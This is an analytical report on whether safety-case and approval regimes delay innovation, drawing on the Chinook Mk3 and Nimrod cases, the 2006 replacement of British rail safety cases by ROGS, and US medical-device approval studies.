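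Operators might have had trouble bringing in newer second-hand trains as well as completely new ones. A train always needed approval for the particular routes it would run on, and the Strategic Rail Authority thought that acceptance procedures made it harder to move trains between companies.

The experience of Siemens shows how much it could cost to bring a new design to Britain. South West Trains ordered 785 vehicles of a type that Siemens had not previously supplied to the British market. Siemens was unsure of getting enough access to the British network for testing, so it spent £10 million making its German test track resemble the lines in southern England. That came to

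£10 million ÷ 785 = about £12,700 per vehicle,

or 1.4 per cent of the average price of about £930,000 for a new vehicle at the time. For an order of 50 vehicles, the same expense would have been £200,000 each, or more than a fifth of the price. A large order could absorb the cost, but a manufacturer hoping to enter the market with a small one might not have tried. Some of this testing would have been necessary without a safety case, because a train that interferes with the signals or cannot draw power properly is of no use to its owner.

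### The Chinook Mk3

In defence, the government both buys the equipment and judges whether it is safe. In 1995 the Ministry of Defence decided to buy eight Chinook transport helicopters, known as the Mk3 or HC3, with improved range, navigation and night vision. They were to cost £259 million and enter service in November 1998. They became one of the best-documented cases of new equipment that the armed forces could not use because nobody could show it was safe.

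The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) explains how this happened. The new displays did not fit in the existing cockpit. The Dutch air force had bought Chinooks with a fully digital cockpit, but the ministry could not afford one. It chose a hybrid that combined some of the old instruments with the new digital displays.

The ministry thought it could base the safety case on the similarity between these displays and the Dutch ones, so the contract did not require anyone to analyse the software's code and documents against British defence standards. But no other Chinook had the same combination of old and new equipment, so the argument from similarity failed. The contractor had delivered all eight helicopters by December 2001, and they met the contract's terms, but the ministry could not show that the flight instruments met its own standards.

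Pilots could fly the helicopters only above 500 feet, clear of cloud, and without relying on the displays. This ruled out everything except limited trials. One of the main electronics contractors later offered access to some of the software data. But the analysis would have been slow and expensive, and might have failed, because the older software did not suit British assessors' methods.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee blamed the Ministry of Defence for delays to its Chinook helicopters. The committee's chairman called it an "appalling decision" to buy the aircraft without securing access to the software's source code, according to UK Parliament's *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009). The ministry then spent five years on negotiations and slow decisions about a technical solution called Fix to Field. In March 2007 it abandoned that solution and decided to convert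 the helicopters to the older Mk2 standard.

FlightGlobal reported that deliveries of the converted helicopters would run from mid-2009 through 2010. The delay can be divided roughly as follows:

| Period | What held up the helicopters |
|---|---|
| November 1998 to January 2002 | Cockpit redesign, other slippage and extra time that the ministry added for clearance work after delivery |
| January 2002 to March 2007 | Lack of evidence that the software was safe, and slow decisions about what to do |
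| March 2007 to mid-2009 | Conversion to the older standard |

Most of the first three years of delay therefore came before the software problem grounded any finished helicopter. A little over two years separated the ministry's decision to convert the helicopters from the first planned delivery. If it had made the same decision in January 2002 and worked at the same pace, the first helicopters could have entered service in spring 2004. On this rough estimate, the safety requirement accounts for about two of the last seven and a half years, and indecision for more than five. The requirement did not force the ministry to take five years to decide, although one could attribute more of the delay to it because the ministry spent those years looking for a way to meet it.

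The ministry could also have avoided much of the problem by putting the requirement in the original contract, because it would have had to ask about the software before the helicopters were built. The price might have risen, or the ministry might have chosen a different cockpit, but it would not have owned eight helicopters it could not use.

The total cost reached about £422 million, £163 million more than the original estimate, according to the National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Chinook Mk3 Helicopters*. FlightGlobal reports that the total included a night-flying package for the existing Chinooks, so not all of the increase came from the eight new ones. The same article says the auditors had described Fix to Field as "well planned, technically mature, and affordable", although it cost £85 million more than the conversion. The ministry dropped it because the conversion would make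 the helicopters available for standard operations two years sooner.

This is a rare recorded case of a new design being lost because its owner could not prove it was safe. The hybrid cockpit may well have worked. But the ministry had chosen it to save money, so its loss is not strong evidence that the safety requirement blocked a major technical advance.

Keeping the helicopters on the ground also put troops at risk. The Public Accounts Committee found that British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. The armed forces modified older Chinooks for night missions, which made the aircraft harder to fly. A safety case that covers only the risk of flying a helicopter leaves out the risk to people who have to travel some other way.

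But the ministry had reasons to be careful about software. Collins, in *NAO report puts software at the heart of Chinook debate*, describes how it had put an earlier fleet of Chinooks into service without its own assessors' approval of the engine-control software. A Chinook crashed on the Mull of Kintyre in Scotland in 1994, killing 29 people, and some specialists suspected a software problem. That explanation is disputed, so the crash does not show what would have happened if the ministry had waived its standards for the Mk3.

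### The Nimrod safety case

While the new Chinooks stayed in storage, the Royal Air Force kept flying the Nimrod, a much older surveillance aircraft with a seriously defective safety case. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe, starting a fire in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

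Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the accident to design changes from the 1960s onwards, which had put fuel close to pipes at about 400 degrees. Nimrods leaked fuel repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s, and the people responsible came to treat the leaks as normal. The aircraft later flew more often as they aged, while the ministry cut funding and reorganised.

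The Nimrod's safety case was the best chance to notice the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the ministry gave the job of writing it to the aircraft's original manufacturers, who took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, when about 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had not been properly dealt with.

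Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that the Nimrod safety case was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He mainly blamed the assumption, shared by everyone involved, that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The people who wrote the safety case therefore looked for support for that assumption and did not seriously ask what might cause the aircraft to crash.

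Haddon-Cave also found that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The claim is fairly convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because the history of leaks was known and anyone who examined the fuselage could have seen that the pipes were hot and close to fuel. Still, somebody would have had to act on the risk once it was identified, at a time when the ministry was short of money.

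The Nimrod safety case did not delay anything. The fleet kept flying while the manufacturers wrote it and afterwards. A rule grounding the aircraft until officials accepted the case would have disrupted operations for years, but it would not have saved XV230 unless those officials had also read the case more critically. The ministry paid for a document that did almost nothing to improve safety. In the North Sea, by contrast, most of the money went on changes to the installations.

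The Chinook and Nimrod cases show that a safety-case requirement can be stricter in practice for new equipment than for old. The ministry would not use the Chinook's new cockpit without proof that it was reliable, while the Nimrod's long service made people less willing to look for faults in it. This encourages the armed forces to keep old equipment, even where new equipment would be safer.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were too long, gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and came from consultants who might never have seen the equipment. He cited similar evidence from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a senior railway inspector said that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". The rail criticisms concerned operators' statutory safety cases and are evidence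 of wasted effort, but they do not show that safety cases delayed trains.

The review also helps explain why safety cases written late are often poor as well as slow. Haddon-Cave complained that cases for old aircraft were often "archaeological" exercises, in which the writers searched through decades of design documents, described the aircraft as designed and ignored how it had aged. He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety specialists at the University of York, who thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written during development. They recommended starting with current hazards and deciding which need action first.

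Even so, Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases. He recommended that it write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line staff a major role. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", so that their writers would not start by assuming the system was safe.

### Military aircraft after the Nimrod review

The government responded by creating a separate regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The regulator began work in April 2010. Safety cases remained part of the system, and the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Airworthiness Maintenance-Processes* lists a manual devoted to them.

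An independent regulator would probably slow some projects at first, because engineers already developing an aircraft might need evidence that nobody had asked them to collect. Two aircraft under development at the time show how hard this effect is to measure.

The first is the Nimrod MRA4, a largely rebuilt version of the Nimrod that the ministry had expected to enter service in 2003. It had still not entered service when the government cancelled it in October 2010. The new authority had existed for only six months by then, so it could not have caused the seven years of delay, though it might have added to them if the project had continued.

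Watchkeeper, an army surveillance drone, is a more plausible example. The ministry ordered it in 2005 and expected to use it from 2010, but did not clear it for service until 2014, so the authority was in place for almost the whole delay. The timing is consistent with the new rules slowing the project, but unresolved technical problems could also explain it. Watchkeeper was also a new kind of aircraft for the army, and in theory the first design of its kind should take longest to approve.

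Military projects were often late before the authority existed. The National Audit Office's *Ministry of Defence Major Projects Report 2008* found that the ministry's major projects fell a further 96 months behind schedule in total in 2007–08 alone. A delay of several years after 2010 is therefore not enough to show that the new regulator caused it. A better test would compare how long similar aircraft took to get from first flight to clearance before and after 2010, and would separate projects that began under the new rules from those that had to adapt to them midway.

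## What changed when British rail gave up the safety case in 2006

The government withdrew the safety-case requirement from British rail in 2006. Applications to the regulator probably became somewhat cheaper and quicker afterwards, and safety kept improving, but there is no good evidence that total costs fell. These results are only weak evidence about whether safety cases had slowed approval, raised costs or prevented accidents, because the new rules kept so much of the old regime.

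### The rules of 1994 and 2000

The *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* came into force on 28 February 1994, as the government was breaking up British Rail. HSE accepted Railtrack's safety case, and Railtrack accepted those of the train companies, which were also its customers.

On 5 October 1999 a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Railtrack and both train companies were operating under accepted safety cases, but these had not ensured that anyone dealt with the signal.

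*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* took effect on 31 December 2000 and made HSE responsible for accepting the train companies' cases as well. Railtrack still advised HSE on whether to accept each one. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiries into Piper Alpha and Ladbroke Grove, also wanted the Railway Inspectorate to assess and approve these cases, according to *Cullen 2 Railtrack 0*, a summary by the trade-union law firm Thompsons.

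### What the old rules cost

HSE commissioned the consultants BOMEL to evaluate the regime and published the study as *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations* (research report RR192). It covered the effects on safety and on companies since 1994, and the position before then. The cost figures, which BOMEL's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2008) reproduces, came mainly from a questionnaire. About half of all duty holders supplied data. BOMEL priced their staff time at 2003 rates, then multiplied the average cost per company by the number of companies.

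On this estimate, the rules cost the industry £51.6 million between 1994 and 2003. Duty holders paid £44.2 million of this, and assessment and audit by HSE, Railtrack and an industry safety body accounted for the other £7.4 million. A typical company, leaving out heritage railways and Railtrack itself, spent the following:

| Cost to a typical company, 1994 to 2003 | £ (2003 prices) |
|---|---|
| Writing two full safety cases, in 1994 and 2000 | 159,000 |
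| Getting them accepted | 73,000 |
| Three-year review in 1997 | 44,000 |
| Material revisions | 74,000 |
| Audits | 43,000 |
| Other continuing costs | 250,000 |
| Total | 643,000 |

BOMEL's yearly figures for writing the cases add up to £159,000. Its stated total is £10,000 lower, which seems to be an addition error.

The average cost of writing a safety case rose from about £75,000 in 1994 to £83,000 in 2000, and the cost of getting it accepted rose from £33,000 to £40,000. A company's second case should have been cheaper than its first because it could reuse its earlier analysis, but the stricter rules of 2000 probably cancelled out the saving. Railtrack's costs did fall, from £5 million for its first case to £1 million for its second.

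These are small sums for a railway. A typical company's ten-year total was less than the price of one new passenger vehicle. If the rules held back new ideas, they must have done so mainly through delay or uncertainty.

The rail figures cover only procedure, not changes to trains or track, so they cannot be compared with the total cost of the offshore rules. The costs of preparing the safety cases are easier to compare. An offshore company spent at least £470,000 on the safety case for one existing installation, about six times what a typical rail company spent on its first case for a whole operation.

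### Which duties went and which stayed

The *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* (ROGS) came into force in two steps, in April and October 2006. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives the main reason for the change as a European directive meant to create a single market in rail services through common safety rules. The government also merged three sets of British regulations into one. It wanted a less bureaucratic process that was quicker for companies and left inspectors more time to visit the railway. In April 2006, responsibility for rail safety also moved from HSE to the Office of Rail Regulation, now the Office of Rail and Road (ORR).

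| Subject | Before 2006 | Under ROGS |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Safety case | Description of the company's safety management system |
| Permission to run on the main line | HSE accepts the safety case | ORR accepts the system and issues a certificate, or an authorisation for whoever manages the track |
| Heritage railways and others running at up to 40 km/h | Safety case | Safety management system, but no certificate |
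| New or altered vehicles and track | Regulator approves them | An independent competent person checks those that add significant risk |
| Relations with Network Rail | Train companies must comply with its safety case | All companies must co-operate |
| Safety-critical staff | Rules based on job titles and working hours; identity cards | Rules based on tasks, competence and fatigue; no cards |
| Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable | Required | Required |

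Unlike a safety case, a safety management system only sets out how the company finds and controls risks, including who is responsible and how the work is checked. In principle, a company could describe its system well without arguing that the remaining risk was acceptable. But companies still had to assess their risks, and a main-line operator still needed the regulator's approval before it could run trains. The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) calls the new requirement "similar" to the old one. Companies also still had to justify their spending on safety. ORR's *Review of the costs and benefits of safety interventions* set out to establish whether companies test reasonable practicability systematically.

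Heritage railways most clearly lost official approval, and they opposed the change. The regulator had mostly checked their new works free of charge. Under ROGS they would need to find a competent person themselves, and small lines without suitable staff would have to pay commercial rates. Abolishing an official approval can therefore raise a company's costs if taxpayers were paying for it and the company must now buy a private one. Tram and light-rail operators doubted that they could rely on checks by the builders of a new line, who were under commercial pressure to hand it over. The government extended the deadline for both groups to apply under the old system to 2008.

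### The before-and-after study

The rail regulator hired BOMEL to measure conditions before ROGS and then follow the industry for three years. GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010) gives the final results, from four surveys with 23 to 28 respondents each.

The baseline survey took place in August and September 2007, at least ten months after the new rules came fully into force. Half of its 26 respondents said ROGS had already changed how their organisation managed safety. The surveys therefore mostly compare the early years of ROGS with later ones, and any comparison with the safety case depends on what respondents remembered of it.

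In the final survey, at the end of 2009, those who could make the comparison answered as follows:

| Compared with the safety case | Answer |
|---|---|
| Applying for a certificate cost less | 6 of 11 |
| Applying for a certificate took less time | 5 of 10 |
| Applying for an authorisation cost less | 5 of 9 |
| Applying for an authorisation took less time | 6 of 10 |
| Maintaining the safety management system cost about the same | 8 of 15 |

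Applications probably became easier for many companies, but the majority view on the cost of certificates would have disappeared if one respondent had answered differently. The few sums that companies reported are also hard to interpret. Three of the four respondents who gave a figure put a first certificate at between £1,000 and £10,000, far below the £123,000 that a typical company spent writing its 2000 safety case and getting it accepted. But in the 2007 survey, two train companies had each reported spending 150 days on their application, which would have cost much more than £10,000 in salaries. Some companies had also spent tens of thousands of pounds developing the safety management system, and they counted that cost separately.

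The answer on maintenance matters more because continuing costs were the largest cost under the old rules. Most companies did not report lower costs, but this does not prove that they valued the work, since ROGS still required much of it.

For new equipment, the main change was who did the checking. Companies most often reported spending between 10 and 49 days a year on the new independent checks. Eight of 15 companies had difficulty finding or appointing a competent person, and eight were unsure when the checks applied. Uncertainty about whether a project needed checking had replaced some of the old uncertainty about what an official would accept.

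The reform was also supposed to move inspectors from reading documents to visiting the railway, as the 2005 rules did offshore. Eleven of 18 respondents said visits lasted as long as they had under the safety case, although a few reported longer visits than in 2007. These answers show little sign of a large shift, though inspectors may have spent the time saved on reading documents visiting other companies or preparing more carefully.

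### Forecast costs and later reviews

The government forecast in 2006 that ROGS would cost businesses between £5.0 million and £9.4 million a year. BOMEL estimated what the old rules would have cost that year by spreading the earlier total over ten years and adding 2 per cent a year for growth:

(£51.6 million ÷ 10) × 1.02³ = £5.5 million.

The forecast therefore gave little reason to expect a saving, at least at first. The two figures cover different things because BOMEL's leaves out the other two sets of regulations that ROGS replaced, and the forecast includes the cost of switching. The Department for Transport's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems*, published in 2021, treats the forecast as a net cost. If that is right, the government expected ROGS to cost businesses more than the rules it replaced, though officials expected savings later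 because companies would have to supply less information.

Nobody knows whether those savings were made. Some of the costs that companies reported for the 2016 review were higher than forecast and others were lower. Few companies had supplied figures, and they had counted different things, partly because the original forecast did not make clear what it included. In its 2016 opinion, *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (as amended)*, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the quality of such reviews, wanted a fuller comparison of forecast and actual costs. The 2021 review did not collect costs from companies, on the grounds that this would burden them too much.

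Companies' opinions of ROGS were mostly favourable. In the survey for the 2016 review, 71 per cent of 56 respondents thought the rules were working well. About a tenth reported unintended effects, such as higher costs and more paperwork, and most of those respondents ran light railways or slow services. In 2021, 74 per cent thought the costs were proportionate to the benefits, but only 32 organisations replied. The department describes this as about 9 per cent of duty holders, but the true share was lower because eight of the 32 were consultancies.

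The 2016 review has more evidence on the procedure behind delays than on results. ORR has up to four months to decide on a certificate. Until 2013 a 28-day consultation could add to this, but it now runs during the same period. Ireland allows only three months, after a stage in which officials read drafts. ORR saw little benefit in copying this, because a train company that wins a franchise cannot start until a fixed date. This supports the prediction that a review adds little delay when it overlaps with other preparations. The 2016 review does not show whether new trains, which had often been late under the old rules, entered service any sooner. A better test would compare the time from order to service for trains ordered before and after 2006.

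ORR's *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 (as amended)* (2021), which gives the survey answers in detail, contains one hint of trouble for new equipment. A respondent complained that confusion between ROGS and companies' licence conditions had affected projects for new vehicles. ORR replied that licence holders could now depart from an industry standard if they developed an equivalent alternative.

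The third review, in 2025, dealt with innovation more directly. According to ORR's *Impact of ROGS* (2026), the review examined how well the rules suited new technology, including AI, and made 11 recommendations intended partly to enable innovation and reduce paperwork. Companies and officials were still looking for paperwork to remove nearly twenty years after the safety case ended. The government plans to stop requiring annual safety reports from main-line operators and to merge the two parts of the safety certificate. ORR is also writing guidance on how the existing duties apply to digital technology.

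### Accidents before and after 2006

Safety was already improving for passengers and staff before the change. BOMEL's baseline report combines deaths and injuries into one score, counting ten major injuries or 200 minor ones as one death. Between 2002 and 2006, the score fell from 69.8 to 53.1 for passengers and from 54.1 to 48.8 for staff, but rose from 62.9 to 87.4 for other members of the public, including trespassers.

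Warning signs of train crashes are more relevant to the safety case, and they improved much faster. Broken rails fell from 444 in 2002 to 227 in 2006. The most dangerous incidents of trains passing red signals, the kind that caused the Ladbroke Grove collision, fell from 105 to 18. By the end of 2003, the industry had fitted equipment that automatically brakes trains at many red signals. This equipment probably explains more of that fall than any document.

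The improvement continued under ROGS. While the safety-case rules were in force, seven main-line accidents each killed four or more people on board a train. That rate implies ten or eleven more between October 2006 and the end of 2025, but there were none. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the railway as safer than in 2005 by "virtually all significant measures". ORR's *Annual report health and safety Britain's railways 2025 2026* (2026) describes overall results in the latest year as broadly stable.

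So the railway did not visibly become more dangerous without the safety case, but other changes could have hidden a small loss of safety caused by the new rules. The investigation branch began work in October 2005, only months before ROGS, and companies had been replacing old trains and improving the track. Companies noticed little difference. In the final survey for GL Noble Denton, 16 of 23 respondents agreed that safety standards were the same as before. A few respondents in 2021 thought that ROGS gave too little attention to unlikely but catastrophic accidents, the kind a safety case is meant to prevent.

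Other European countries could be compared with Britain because the same directive applied to them. If Britain's accident rate improved more slowly after 2006 than the rates of countries that had never required safety cases, the repeal might be a cause. The 2016 review covered Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, but it compared their laws and procedures, not their accidents or costs.

The worst accident under ROGS happened on a tramway. In November 2016 a tram overturned on a sharp bend at Sandilands in Croydon, killing seven passengers. The accident is hard to attribute to lighter rules. The safety-case rules had not covered tramways, and ROGS required them to have a safety management system, though not a certificate. The Croydon line had also opened in 2000, when new tramways still needed the regulator's approval. After the accident ORR reviewed how it regulated tramways and helped the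 industry set up its own safety standards board, but it did not bring back the safety case.

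## Medical devices: studies of approval rules and of required safety cases

Research on how approval affects innovation is strongest for medical devices. Regulators treat similar products differently and record every application, so researchers can compare products that needed more approval with products that needed less. But most of this research tests approval rules in general, not safety cases. It is good evidence about the effects of paying for evidence and waiting for a regulator, which companies under a safety-case regime also have to do, but not about the value of the structured safety argument itself. Two kinds of medical product have something close to a compulsory safety case, infusion pumps in the United States and health software in England, but there is much less evidence about the effects of these requirements.

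### How devices reach the American market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of device into one of three risk classes. The figures in this table come from Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*.

| Class | Share of device types | Examples | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost of dealing with the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | 41% | Tongue depressors, ventilator tubing | Registration of the factory | No figure |
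| II (moderate risk) | 56% | Infusion pumps, daily-wear contact lenses | 510(k) clearance | $24 million |
| III (high risk) | 2% | Coronary stents | Premarket approval | $75 million |

The costs are from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which had an interest in making regulation look expensive.

To get 510(k) clearance, a company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For premarket approval, it usually has to run clinical trials to show that the device is safe and works. The Ministry of Defence tried an argument similar to the 510(k) one for the displays in its Chinook helicopters.

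Both routes resemble a safety-case regime in that the company cannot sell the device until the regulator accepts its evidence. But a clinical trial measures what happens to patients, while in a safety case the company identifies what could go wrong and argues that the designers have dealt with it.

### The first device of a kind

In theory, the first device of its kind should take longest to approve, and American records show that it does. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device in a new category spent 34 per cent longer in approval than later ones, a difference of 7.2 months. These figures imply approval times of about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones.

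By Stern's rough estimate, a delay of this length costs at least 7 per cent of what a company spends to bring a new high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* puts the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of average spending of $94 million.

Stern found that approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, which suggests that the delays were not mainly due to reviewers needing time to understand it. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes her example of implantable defibrillators. The FDA first approved one in 1983, and from 1998 it gave some modified versions a new product code. These took longer to approve, although the FDA had been evaluating defibrillators for fifteen years. The delay seems to have arisen because the new code came without clear criteria for approval.

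After the FDA published guidance on what it wanted, approval times fell by 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, 5.5 for intravascular stents, 4.9 for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 for heart valves. Some of the reduction may have happened anyway, because the FDA tends to write guidance after its reviewers have gained experience from several applications. Even so, the reductions are large compared with the 7.2 months that pioneers lose.

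These results count against the earlier prediction that missing evidence about the equipment is the likelier cause when new designs still wait much longer for approval after decades of decisions. For medical devices, unclear requirements seem to have mattered more. The railway panels that approved new trains also had unclear requirements. To avoid this kind of delay, a safety-case regulator probably needs to publish examples of what it has accepted.

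Small firms have the most reason to let a rival go first, because they are least able to afford the wait. In an earlier version of Stern's study, they made up only 7 to 17 per cent of the pioneers in medical devices, compared with 36 to 55 per cent in drugs. Earlier research had found that the first product has an advantage in approval in drugs. The gap may reflect this difference in approval, but the two industries differ in many other ways.

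### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Stern's study compares devices that all needed approval. Rogers's study is closer to an experiment, because it examines what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device to a less strictly regulated class. The FDA moved twelve types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and many more from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

The method compares the change in the reclassified types with the change in similar types that were not reclassified. For example, the FDA announced in 1994 that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses to Class II, but left extended-wear lenses in Class III. If patents for both kinds had risen equally, Rogers would attribute none of the rise to the lighter rules. The timing of these decisions depended more on procedure than on technology. The contact-lens decision took about ten years, largely because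 the evidence was in companies' confidential applications. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before the moves, which makes it more credible that the rules caused the later difference.

The table gives the main results per device type per year, using Rogers's preferred comparison group. "Uncertain" marks changes that are not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

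| Outcome | III to II: before | III to II: change | II to I: before | II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 | +11.6 | 16.5 | +10.4 (uncertain) |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 | +6.4 | 7.5 | +5.4 |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | – | – |
| Hospitalisations reported | 0.25 | +3.0 | 0.14 | −1.8 |
| Deaths reported | 0.08 | +0.9 (uncertain) | 0.21 | −0.4 (uncertain) |

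Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patents by about 140 per cent and new submissions by about 315 per cent. The later patents received more citations and had higher market values. One, for a soft contact lens, was worth an estimated $930 million. Submissions jumped immediately, partly because companies had products waiting or already on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as one would expect if companies had started new research. Rogers found no sign that similar device types lost patents at the same time, so companies do not seem to have simply moved their engineers from one device to another.

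Companies with little experience of FDA approval gained most. New submissions rose by about 850 per cent among the least experienced firms and by about 50 per cent among the most experienced. The rate at which companies submitted a device to the FDA for the first time rose sevenfold, though only from one company every fourteen years per device type to about one every two years. Most of these companies were genuinely new, and of twenty new makers of spinal implants that Rogers checked, only one was a subsidiary of another company. This is good evidence for the prediction that heavy approval rules favour firms that have already learned the procedure.

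The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in the preferred comparison but is clearer in two others. The move also reduced payments for procedures that use these devices by about 27 per cent. Rogers gives the fall as 32 per cent, but that treats a change of 0.32 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. Only 15 device types had usable price data.

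### Did lighter rules cause more harm?

Rogers summarises the findings as showing no increase in severe adverse events, but the results for devices leaving Class III are less reassuring. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type, from an average of one every four years. The increase is statistically significant in the preferred comparison, and about the same size but not significant in the other two. Deaths may also have risen. Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, described the results on harm in an earlier version as "Mixed signs, somewhat noisy".

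Companies brought far more products to market, so reports of harm may have risen because doctors treated many more patients with these devices, rather than because each device became more dangerous. Rogers could not check this, because only three of the twelve device types could be matched to insurance records of how often doctors used them. The study therefore does not establish whether the extra innovation reduced safety.

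For devices moving from Class II to Class I, reported harm fell relative to the comparison group. The relative fall in hospitalisations is larger than the number reported before the change, which is possible only because reports increased in the comparison group. Rogers estimates the reduction at 61 to 71 per cent of what would otherwise have happened. The result also holds for 15 device types where Rogers could adjust for how often doctors used them.

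Rogers argues that less regulation made the devices safer because companies became easier to sue. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave many Class II devices substantial protection in court, which they lost when they moved to Class I. Two tests support this explanation. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit because they cannot escape a large claim through bankruptcy as easily as small ones can. And when the FDA moved another group of devices in 2015, after the legal protection had already ended, safety did not improve.

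A safety-case regime need not weaken liability in this way, because offshore operators remain responsible for their platforms after HSE accepts their cases. Removing such a regime might therefore not produce the safety gain that Rogers found.

The FDA also chose these types of device for their good safety record or well-understood risks, rather than at random, and the 1998 group had to have no recent reported deaths. Rogers accepts that the results apply to such devices and not to a typical one. The results also concern improvements to existing technologies, because radically new devices start in Class III.

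Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II reduced the proportion of serious reports only if the device had been on the market for more than about 30 years. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold was about 63 years. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to a limited number of cases. The pattern makes sense, though, because strict review is most useful while people are still discovering how a device fails, and less useful once engineers know the common failures and have written standards for them.

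### How much testing is worth the wait

Rogers measured what companies gained from lighter rules. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) tried to weigh the harm from waiting against the value of the information from testing. They studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, using monthly prices and sales at hospitals in Europe and the United States from 2004 to 2013.

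In those years, private bodies certified stents in the European Union and checked only that they were safe. The FDA also required proof that they worked, which often meant a large randomised trial. European doctors therefore had more stents to choose from, on average 39 compared with 11 in the United States. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States, and the rest arrived ten months later on average.

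American doctors knew more about the stents they did have. Researchers had published trials of 85 per cent of the stents the FDA approved, with an average of 1,313 patients. The figures for stents sold only in Europe were 20 per cent and 280 patients.

Grennan and Town tested whether this extra information was useful by comparing stents on sale in Europe that were going through American trials at the time with stents that were not. Doctors' use of the stents in trials increased and became steadier, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials. Their use of the other stents did not change in either way. Doctors seem to have learned almost nothing about a stent's quality just by using it, probably because nobody systematically collected the results.

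The two economists then built a model of how testing reduces uncertainty. In the model, each month of trials adds the same amount of precision, defined as one divided by the variance. Their rounded estimates imply approximately

σ² = 1 ÷ (27.7 + 1.9T),

where σ measures uncertainty about a stent's quality and T is the number of months of trials beyond the European requirements. The first twelve months reduce σ from 0.19 to 0.14, but the next twelve reduce it only to 0.12. Testing therefore has diminishing returns, while every extra month delays the product and costs about $1.6 million.

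| Testing before sale | Uncertainty (σ) | Heart patients examined who receive a stent | Average loss per stent from overestimating its quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 12.5% | $1,096 |
| European requirements | 0.19 | 24.0% | $560 |
| 6 months more | 0.16 | 26.4% | $429 |
| 12 months more | 0.14 | 27.9% | $348 |
| 18 months more | 0.13 | 29.0% | $292 |
| 30 months more | 0.11 | 30.3% | $221 |

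The first row suggests that testing can help an industry grow. The model predicts that if stents were not tested at all, doctors would use about half as many because they would not trust them.

The best policy in the model was to require 16 to 17 months of trials beyond the European requirements. This would have raised the total benefit to patients and companies in Europe by about 4 to 6 per cent. That gain shrinks by more than half when the model includes what European doctors learned from American trials. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one.

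Even a policy that is best overall can exclude many products. With twelve extra months of trials, 76 new stents would enter the market over ten years if every company paid for the trials, but only 32 would enter if companies dropped the stents they expected to lose money on. This would hurt patients less than losing 44 average stents, because the first products to disappear tend to be the worst. But nearly all the technological progress in the period came from greater variety rather than higher average quality, and niche products are the least likely to earn back the cost of a trial.

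The best length of testing also depends on the product. If uncertainty about new stents had been half as large, extra trials would have brought almost no benefit. If no stents had existed before 2004, the best length would have been only 7 or 8 months, because patients would have lost more by waiting. If doctors could have learned as much from stents in use as from trials, no extra trials would have been needed before sale, and the total benefit would have been 15 to 18 per cent higher. The calculation assumes collecting this information costs nothing, so the real gain would be smaller.

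The finding about uncertainty and Rogers's finding about age both suggest that strict approval is worth more for a new and poorly understood product than for a familiar one.

Grennan and Town's result has two limits. First, the model takes the stents that companies invented as given, so it leaves out any that nobody developed because approval would take too long. Rogers's results suggest that this loss could be large. Second, both regions required stents to be safe, so the study compares levels of evidence about how well a stent works, whereas a safety case is mainly about harm.

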